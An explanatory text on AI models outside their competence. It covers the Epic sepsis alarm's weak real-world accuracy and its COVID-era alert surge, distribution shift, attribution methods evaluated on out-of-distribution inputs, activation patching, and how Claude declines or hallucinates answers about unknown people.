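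Interactive explanations made the model's help feel more useful to people in the defendant tasks, but did not reliably improve their decisions. In a follow-up analysis, people who had used the explanations were more likely to fixate on age and race, and less likely to identify the features that most influenced the model's predictions.

Interviews from a small pilot study suggest one reason explanations are hard to use. Participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuition. One questioned why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release. The researchers thought the pattern might be real, since people facing serious charges may be more careful. A participant looking at the coloured features could not tell this surprising but possibly valid reason from a shortcut.

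## A hospital sepsis alarm when the patients change

A medical model can leave its domain of competence within the same hospital if the patients change. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is hard to recognise early, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records software that many US hospitals use, released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. The first version works like the toy program for cats and dogs, but with many more inputs. It adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the sum into a risk score. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches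 a threshold that the hospital has set.

### A model weaker than advertised

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the alarm on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the threshold at 6, the alarm went off in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerted patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. An alarm is most useful when a patient with sepsis has not received antibiotics in time, and it caught sepsis in only 183 such stays.

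Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had taken its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another evaluation in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

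In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it reduces false positives. A higher threshold does reduce false positives, but it would also make the alarm miss even more cases, and it wouldn't change the AUROC.

The study ended before the pandemic began, so the pandemic caused none of this. Some of the gap may come from differences between Michigan's patients and those Epic used, but the definition of sepsis also matters a great deal. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits and got an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they applied to the same patients. Karandeep Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis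 was not the clinically meaningful one.

### More alerts from fewer patients

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to a distribution shift. One of them chaired the committee that decided to switch off the alerts. They write that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. Many patients now had a fever because of a virus. They also mention changes in who the patients were, which would be a covariate shift.

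*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts in four health systems and aligned each hospital's counts to the date of its first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
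| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues say this can explain the rise in the share of patients with alerts. But the absence of healthier patients can't account for the whole rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off the alarm, 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than those in the same beds a few weeks earlier, or whom the model scored as sicker.

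The study didn't measure accuracy, so we don't know how many of these alerts were wrong. Some were probably right, since COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found viral sepsis in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive coronavirus test at five Massachusetts hospitals. But hospitals had mostly designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment.

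The evidence for a harmful shift is therefore weaker than the evidence that the model was already poor. Before the pandemic, seven in eight of the patients it flagged at Michigan did not have sepsis, and the extra alerts during the pandemic came when staff had the least time to check them. Switching the alarm off was reasonable whether or not its accuracy had changed. The nurses noticed the problem from the number of alerts, without an explanation of any of them.

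### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

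| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Patients without sepsis who set off an alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so the new one is clearly better, but it still varies a lot between hospitals. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

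The new version also has a stated knowledge limit. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, because early tests showed these scores were unreliable. The researchers followed this advice, which excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases from the results. The rule is sensible, but it leaves these patients without a usable score when their sepsis begins.

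Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system for five and a half months in 2024 and found no decline in its performance. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the new version flagged 21.2% of visits, and 11.4% of those involved sepsis. At every threshold, at least half of the alerts were false.

Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still had the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that, in two county emergency departments in Texas, the first version detected only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

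### The same alarm with fewer cases to find

A label shift can make an alarm much less trustworthy without altering anything in the alarm. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90% of patients with sepsis and stays silent for 90% of those without it. In a ward of 1,000 patients, 10% have sepsis:

- 100 patients have sepsis, and 90 of them set off the alarm.
- 900 do not, and 90 of them set it off too.
- 90 of the 180 alerts are right, or 50%.

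Later only 2% of patients have sepsis, though the disease looks the same in those who have it:

- 20 patients have sepsis, and 18 of them set off the alarm.
- 980 do not, and 98 of them set it off.
- 18 of the 116 alerts are right, or about 16%.

In general, if π is the share of patients with sepsis,

share of alerts that are right = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π))

Suppose a patient has a temperature of 39.2 °C, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The model gives her the same score in both periods, and an attribution divides the score among these signs in the same way. The attribution is accurate both times, but it contains no information about π, which depends on the other patients. An out-of-distribution detector would not help either, because the model has seen many patients like her, and the same may be true of everyone else on the ward. A notice that about one alert in six is currently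 a real case would be more useful to her nurse than a perfect explanation of her score.

The AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. Among the four health systems, MetroHealth's alarm had the highest AUROC and the lowest rate of false alarms, yet its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon (6.4% of visits) and nothing else had differed, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

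If only the frequency of sepsis, π, has changed, the hospital can calculate it from the share of patients who set off the alarm, which is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π. If 11.6% of patients set off the alarm, π is 2%.

The same calculation gives a badly wrong answer if the assumption is false. Suppose the share of patients with alerts rises from 18% to 26%. Under a label shift, sepsis has doubled to 20% of patients, and 69% of alerts are right. If instead sepsis is as common as before but a new virus is giving other patients fevers, the alarm may now go off for 19% of those without sepsis. The share with alerts is again 26%, but only 35% of alerts are right. Staff should trust the alarm more than before in the first case and less in the second, but they can't tell from the number of alerts which case they are in.

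### Comparing explanations in bulk

Thousands of explanations together can sometimes reveal a shift that an explanation of one alert can't. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation shift as a difference between the distributions of a model's attributions on its original data and on new data.

They use attributions called Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. A player's Shapley value is the amount that player adds to the team's winnings, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the input features and the winnings are the prediction. For a simple weighted sum of independent features, the value of feature j is

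Sⱼ = aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where aⱼ is the feature's weight, xⱼ the patient's value and μⱼ the average. If each degree of fever adds 2 points and the average temperature is 37 °C, a temperature of 39 °C contributes 4 points.

The method computes these values for a held-back set of old cases and for the new cases, then trains a second classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart. It doesn't need the correct answers for the new cases. If the second classifier's AUROC is near 0.5, the model is using its inputs much as before. If the AUROC is higher, the second classifier's weights indicate which features the model is using differently.

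Mougan and colleagues tried this on artificial data with 50,000 cases in each set. In one experiment, two features each kept the same distribution, but a correlation of 0.2 appeared between them. Statistical tests on each feature separately found no change, while tests on the attributions found a clear one. In another, a feature that had nothing to do with the answer shifted, and the attributions correctly stayed the same. In a third, two features swapped ranges. The two changes cancelled out, so the predictions had the same distribution as before, but the attributions showed that the features' contributions to them had changed.

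The first of these results makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a classifier trained on the raw inputs also detected the new correlation. The advantage of explanation shift over such a classifier is that it ignores changes in features the model doesn't use. That can also be a weakness. If the sepsis model has no input for a coronavirus test, its attributions can't include one, even when the virus is causing the false alarms.

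Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the 2014 census records of Californians to predict who travels more than 20 minutes to work, then applied it to 2018 records. The attributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. The result shows that the method can locate a change in a model's behaviour, but not that the predictions in Puerto Rico were worse. The researchers say their method can neither detect a concept shift nor predict a loss of accuracy.

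The size of an explanation shift is also a poor guide to its importance. In the ward where sepsis fell from 10% to 2% of patients, the share of alerts that were correct fell from a half to a sixth. Yet a classifier given only which patients had set off the alarm would distinguish the two periods with an AUROC of 0.53, only slightly better than chance, though full attributions would probably do better.

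### Dividing up a fall in performance

When a hospital does have correct answers from both periods, it can ask how much of a fall in performance comes from each change. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, supplied the basis for this at Amazon, though they explained changes in data rather than in performance. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph splits the joint distribution into one mechanism per variable:

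P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xⱼ | causes of Xⱼ)

An analyst can then replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and record the effect of each replacement. That effect depends on which replacements came before it, so the researchers average it over all the orders, which again gives Shapley values.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply this to a model's performance. Suppose an alarm's error rate rises from 10% to 20% after the mix of patients and the link between symptoms and sepsis both change. With only the new mix, the error rate would be 14%, and with only the new link it would be 12%. The new mix adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6 points. The new link adds 2 or 6, so its share is 4, and the two shares add up to the full 10 points. Nobody can observe a hospital where only one of the changes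 has happened, so the method estimates the 14% and 12% by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones.

The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from Midwestern hospitals and used in the South. They had removed older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew age should explain part of the rise in error. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. Adding older patients to the training data removed over a third of the performance gap, and worked better than retraining with the 250 Southern patients available. In a second study, on tissue images from five hospitals, most of the lost accuracy came from changes in the images rather than in the link between image and diagnosis.

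These results depend on strong assumptions. The analyst must know the causal graph and have data on every variable in it, and the mechanisms must change independently. The new data must also contain only kinds of cases that occurred in the old data. The same fall in performance can have different causes depending on the direction of the graph's arrows, and the data generally can't be used alone to determine which graph is right. The pandemic would have broken at least one assumption, because the old data contain no patients with COVID-19, and leaving the disease out of the graph would omit an important variable.

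*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer method that doesn't need a detailed causal graph. It divides the loss in performance between changed inputs and changed outcomes, then among individual variables. It also gives confidence intervals, which matter when recent labelled cases are few. The paper's example is a model that predicts hospital readmission and does badly for people with heart failure. Retraining may help if these patients' other illnesses really differ, but if staff merely record diagnoses differently, the hospital may do better to fix the records.

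A small drop in a model's average accuracy can hide a large drop for a small group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The paper's method first tests whether performance has fallen unacceptably for any sufficiently large group. If it has, the method looks for a few variables whose shift could explain the fall. It lists a variable as a possible cause when the data fail to rule it out, so with few cases the list may include variables that played no part, and an expert has to check it.

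Other work extends the approach beyond tables of patient data. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies models that outline brain lesions, and separates the effect of a new scanner from the effect of radiologists drawing the outlines differently. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) expands the causal graph to include the software that prepares the data, so that an analyst can trace a shift to a failed job that fills a column with empty values. Hospitals need this because a routine update to a records system can unintentionally change the definition of a model's inputs, as Finlayson and colleagues warn.

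### What only fresh labels can show

Without diagnoses for recent patients, a hospital can detect changes in its patients, its alerts or the model's attributions. It can't detect a pure concept shift, and it can't measure a loss of accuracy unless it assumes that some part of the distribution has stayed the same. Data from recent patients without diagnoses may not help much to repair the model either. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 missed one more of every 11 cases in 2017 to 2019, and raised seven more false alarms per 89 patients without sepsis. Retraining on data up to 2016 left about as many missed cases with 1,500 unlabelled recent patients added as without them.

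Fresh labels can also be wrong. The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, under which a patient has sepsis only if a clinician has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk, though the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the new version replaced the old. A hospital can avoid the problem by running the model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, as Dutta and colleagues did. Finlayson and colleagues recommend considering this whenever a model enters a new clinical setting. But even in a silent test, a patient with sepsis is labeled as not having it if no doctor suspects and treats it.

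## Explanation methods that test a model on inputs it never saw

Explaining a hospital model's output may take the model outside its domain of competence, even if the hospital's patients have not changed. Many attribution methods alter part of the input, run the model again and use the change in the output to measure that part's importance. To explain a sepsis score, a program may combine one patient's temperature with other patients' pulse and blood pressure, and some of these combinations may never occur in a living person. The explanation then depends on the model's output for unfamiliar kinds of records, even though the patient's own record is of a familiar kind.

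### Hiding part of the input

The simplest version, occlusion, slides a grey square across a photograph and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls at each position. Suppose a classifier assigns a 90% probability to a picture showing a dog. If that drops to 30% with the square over the ears and to 88% with the square over the grass, the ears score 60 points and the grass scores 2.

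*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes two popular methods that alter an image many times. RISE hides random parts of the image and credits each part according to the scores of the versions that left it visible. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on the altered images and uses the weights as the attribution. Shapley values also require removing inputs. For example, calculating what a patient's temperature adds to a score requires the model's output without the temperature, but most models can't run with an input missing.

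According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), methods that hide parts of an input come closer to faithful attribution than gradients alone, because they measure how the model behaves when evidence is present or absent. But a photograph with grey squares over it is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so the classifier's output may mean little. If the output changes when a grey square covers an animal's ears, the cause may be the missing ears or the square itself.

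### Four formulas that agree on every real case

Suppose two thermometers sit in the same factory tank, and a model computes an alarm score from their readings, x₁ and x₂. Each reading is 0 for normal or 1 for hot. The two readings are always equal in the training data, so the four formulas below make identical predictions on that data. The table shows what happens when an explanation method starts from a hot tank, (1, 1), and sets x₁ to 0.

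| Formula | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (0, 1) | Importance of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | 1 | −10 | 11 |

No test on data from the tank could distinguish these models, but the importance of the first thermometer ranges from 0 to 11 across them. All the differences come from the point (0, 1), which never occurred.

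Shapley values make the choice explicit, because the user has to decide how to fill in a hidden reading. The user can draw it from all of that thermometer's readings, regardless of what the other thermometer shows, or only from cases that match the known reading, so that a hidden x₂ is always 1 when x₁ is 1. If the tank is hot half the time, the average output is 0.5, and the Shapley values at (1, 1) divide up the remaining 0.5.

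| Formula | Ignoring the other reading: x₁, x₂ | Matching the other reading: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The right-hand column is the same in every row because matching never evaluates the model at an impossible point. Whichever reading becomes known first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each reading 0.25.

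### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the middle column. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output no matter how the features are related in the world, so finding the effect of x₂ requires changing x₂ alone. By this standard, giving x₂ half the credit is a mistake when the model's formula contains only x₁.

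Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for filling in realistic values, because training does nothing to control a complex model's answers to impossible inputs. They tested this on artificial data with a known explanation. Each ordinary case had 20 readings close to the same value, either 0 or 1, while in an outlier the first five readings were close to the opposite value. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation would give those five readings the highest scores. Explanations that spliced unrelated cases together got this wrong for a quarter of outliers when the readings had very little noise and for two-thirds when they had the most. The splicing created outliers of its own by mixing readings near 0 with readings near 1. Filling in realistic values produced far fewer errors. Frye and colleagues also warn that people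 can exploit this weakness to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. For a bank's loan model, they recommend staying true to the model, since a rejected applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision. When they set applicants' features to their averages one at a time, in order of attribution, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the true-to-model order. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model like theirs, a feature's true-to-model attribution is exactly the amount by which the score changes when the feature moves to its average.

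Their example for staying true to the data is the search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The true-to-data attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model did not use. But preparing the calculation took six hours. Fitting a different model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, worked about as well and took seconds.

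True-to-model attributions give someone worried about a model's limits information that true-to-data attributions don't. If the first thermometer fails and reads 0 in a hot tank, the fourth formula outputs −10, and its true-to-model attributions of 5.5 and −5 give some warning of this. Its true-to-data attributions are the same as those of the harmless average. But the large true-to-model attributions would mislead an operator whose thermometers both work, because in practice the two readings never disagree.

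Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) argue in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that true-to-model attributions are too sensitive to the model's behaviour outside the data, and that true-to-data attributions depend so heavily on the input distribution that they can mislead. Their compromise is to change inputs directly but query the model only where data exist. This method can't distinguish the four formulas either, because they agree at all those points.

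### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, but the original network had never learned to use it in that form.

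Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, is a test of attribution methods. The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A good method should identify the pixels that matter most to accuracy, so accuracy should fall further than it does after replacing randomly chosen pixels.

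On three image collections, four attribution methods did no better than random removal when the model was retrained after the pixels were removed. Adebayo and colleagues later tried the same four methods on planted shortcuts. A comparison without retraining showed three of the four, and they seemed to work because removing the pixels they chose reduced accuracy quickly. Two other methods, which combine many noisy copies of an attribution by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random removal after retraining.

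Retraining takes computing time, and it also means the tester measures a new network instead of the one that needed explaining. The new network can learn from pixels the old one ignored. If two parts of an image carry the same information, removing one may not reduce accuracy at all, even if the original network relied entirely on that part.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another reason why good methods can fail this test. Part of an object can get a negative score because it is stronger evidence for something else. The wheels of a bus, for example, might get one because they suggest a truck. ROAR removes the highest scores first and leaves the wheels in place, so a new network can learn to recognise buses by them. Accuracy then stays high, and the attribution method is rated poorly even though its scores were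 reasonable.

They propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and adjusting only the network's last layer instead of training a new network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and it leaves most of the explained model unchanged. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, but with full retraining, and found that it barely separated good methods from bad ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further fault, a persistent "blurriness bias", in both the original test, ROAR, and a successor called ROAD. A high score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is accurate.

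### Hidden words

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that strange inputs are a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On such inputs, the explanation also reflects the model's random starting point and the settings its designers chose. Hase and colleagues think the usual argument against strange inputs is too weak. If hiding a word lowers a particular model's confidence, then hiding the word caused the fall, and there is no other cause to separate out.

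They imagine a model that learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a method that explains each label by replacing the word with a placeholder and measuring how much the rating drops. Training never included the placeholder, so the model's response to it is largely an accident. Suppose the model rates "delightful" 95% positive. If it rates the placeholder 90% positive, the word gets an importance of 5 points. Another model, trained on the same words from a different random start, might rate the placeholder 20% positive, which would give the word an importance of 75 points.

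Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, supplements every training text with a copy that has the same correct answer but most of its words hidden at random, so the model also learns from texts with gaps. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six collections of text. When the researchers hid random words in test texts, models trained this way were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones.

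Explanations of the retrained models often scored worse on the standard tests. With one method of finding important words, removing those words lowered the model's confidence by up to 24 points less than it had before retraining. Hase and colleagues conclude that explanations of ordinary models had looked good because odd inputs easily push those models' confidence towards 0 or 1. Retraining is a convincing remedy for developers who can plan for explanations before training. It doesn't help an outside auditor who has to explain a finished model, and the random start may still have some influence.

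A large language model can respond to odd text in more ways than a classifier can. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural wording may cause the model to refuse, and someone running a removal test could mistake that refusal for the effect of the missing words.

### What to put in the gap

If retraining is impossible, the choice of replacement matters a great deal. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 replacements, including black, noise and local averages, on thousands of image explanations. It used two common tests of attribution accuracy. Deletion replaces the most important pixels first and measures how fast the model's score falls, while Insertion starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first.

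The ranking of attribution methods under Deletion changed with how the deleted pixels were replaced. The researchers proved that this can happen even in a linear model, where one group of methods is optimal when pixels are replaced with zeros and another is optimal when random noise is added. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but on average 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. The wildlife-camera study measured attribution accuracy with a version of Insertion, so its measure has the same weakness.

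*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, tested black and white masks with values 10 standard deviations below and above the average, outside the range of every test image. It also tested attention masking, which makes the network skip the hidden patch. This avoids choosing a replacement colour but requires a transformer. When Hase and colleagues compared five ways to hide words, attention masking and the placeholder disturbed ordinary models least.

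A more natural-looking option is to have an image generator fill the gap with something plausible. Picard and colleagues explain the danger with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the tester removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the image is a winter scene. The prediction hardly changes, so the snow looks unimportant. A generator could likewise restore a hospital's marker on an X-ray, hiding the shortcut that the engineer needs to find. For each network, Picard and colleagues instead compute an image that produces almost no activity just before the last layer. This image removes more information and stays closer to familiar images, though it doesn't fully achieve either aim.

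In tabular data, a program can fill in hidden values from similar cases. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses the training cases that are closest on the features still visible. If a patient has a temperature of 39.2 °C and the pulse is hidden, the method takes a pulse from other patients with high fevers. This works less well as the number of visible features grows, because fewer patients match on all of them. It is also slow, since 20 features have more than a million possible subsets and each needs its own estimate. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to get these estimates from large models already trained on many tables.

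*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any such helper model may also be inaccurate, and lists validating it as an open problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found in an audit that Shapley values with realistic replacements made human analysts significantly more confident but no more accurate.

Qiu and colleagues keep the strange images and give them less weight. They multiply the classifier's probability for each altered image by a familiarity score s:

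s = (m(altered) − m(grey)) / (m(original) − m(grey))

Here m is the image's greatest similarity to any known class, and "grey" is the fully covered image. The score is capped between 0 and 1. It improved the explanations in the paper's tests and needs no image generator. But covering a dog's head probably makes the image less similar to every class, so the score may measure how much of the dog is missing as well as how strange the mask is.

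### Swapping activations inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability face the same problem when they alter the numbers inside a network, called activations, instead of its input. In activation patching, they run the network on one input and replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input. For example, a language model might continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are". If activations copied from "The key near the cabinet" change this to "is", the researcher concludes that they encode whether the subject is singular or plural.

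*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swapping part of one internal state into another often creates a state that no real input produces. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), which includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

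Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect the later layers. Others produce the expected answer by a route that the network never normally uses. In a small worked example, two units detect class A, and a third is inactive on every natural input. When the researchers add the average difference between the classes to a case of class B, the network answers "A". But in one of the two cases the whole score comes from the third unit, so the experiment seems to confirm a theory about the first two units even though neither contributed to the result. Grant and colleagues partly address this problem with a penalty that keeps altered states close to the average of natural ones with the intended meaning. They warn that this lowers the risk without ruling out hidden routes.

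One safeguard is to measure how unusual the altered state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, does this with the Mahalanobis distance. It flags states with a distance above 2, and treats a flagged state as harmful if the swap had at least a tenth of the original effect. But a swap that works through the network's normal route should also have a large effect, so this rule could reject sound experiments.

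Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such safeguards by planting hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful swaps had depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural state identified these swaps with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. This is worse than guessing, because the swaps that used a hidden route tended to be closer to natural states than the others. The AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of route.

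Their own test reruns the network after the swap, holding each later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The AUROC was 0.82 or higher when the hidden route pushed individual units out of their usual range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

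In unmodified models from two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen searched the newer Qwen2.5-7B for effective swaps after excluding the directions that normally carry the information. About 30% of the successful swaps on a grammar task relied on out-of-range activity, and the test could have missed others that used only unusual combinations of in-range activity.

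## Language models asked about people they do not know

In the activation-patching experiments on grammar, researchers altered a language model's internal state to find out how it chooses between "is" and "are". Researchers have used similar experiments to find out how a model declines a question it can't answer, and why it sometimes invents an answer instead.

Unlike the bird classifier, a language model has no fixed list of possible answers. It builds an answer piece by piece and can produce any name, date or title. A question about a person the model doesn't know may also be worded normally, so a detector for strange wording wouldn't flag it. For example, "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" has the same form as "When was the player LeBron James born?", and a date fits as the answer to both, although Wilson Brown doesn't exist.

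In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations. A user who asked once would have seen a precise date and no warning, though asking three times would have shown that at least two of the dates were wrong.

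### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The first response is typical of pretraining, in which a model learns to continue a huge collection of texts. The second comes from fine-tuning, later training in which developers teach the model to behave as an assistant.

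The researchers built a second model to see how Claude produces the apology. This model imitates part of Claude's computation with 30 million features, which are units of internal activity that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a rhyme. For one question at a time, the researchers drew a diagram showing which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. Because the diagram describes the second model, they checked its predictions by changing the same features in Claude.

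When the question is about Michael Batkin, features related to sport make the model more likely to name one, but "can't answer" features have a stronger opposite effect. These features are active when an assistant lacks information or corrects a user's question, and they are turned on by features that respond to chat formatting in general. Declining therefore seems to be the default in a chat. Features that respond to unfamiliar names also make the model more likely to decline. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

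The toy program that mistook a sheep for a dog could not answer "neither". Claude defaults to something like "neither" unless there is evidence that it is familiar with the person, which is much safer.

The researchers tested this account by turning groups of features up or down:

| Question | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Known-answer features up | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
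| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Known-answer features down | Sometimes replies with a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Unfamiliar-name features up | Still doesn't decline |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Known-answer features up | Invents an answer |
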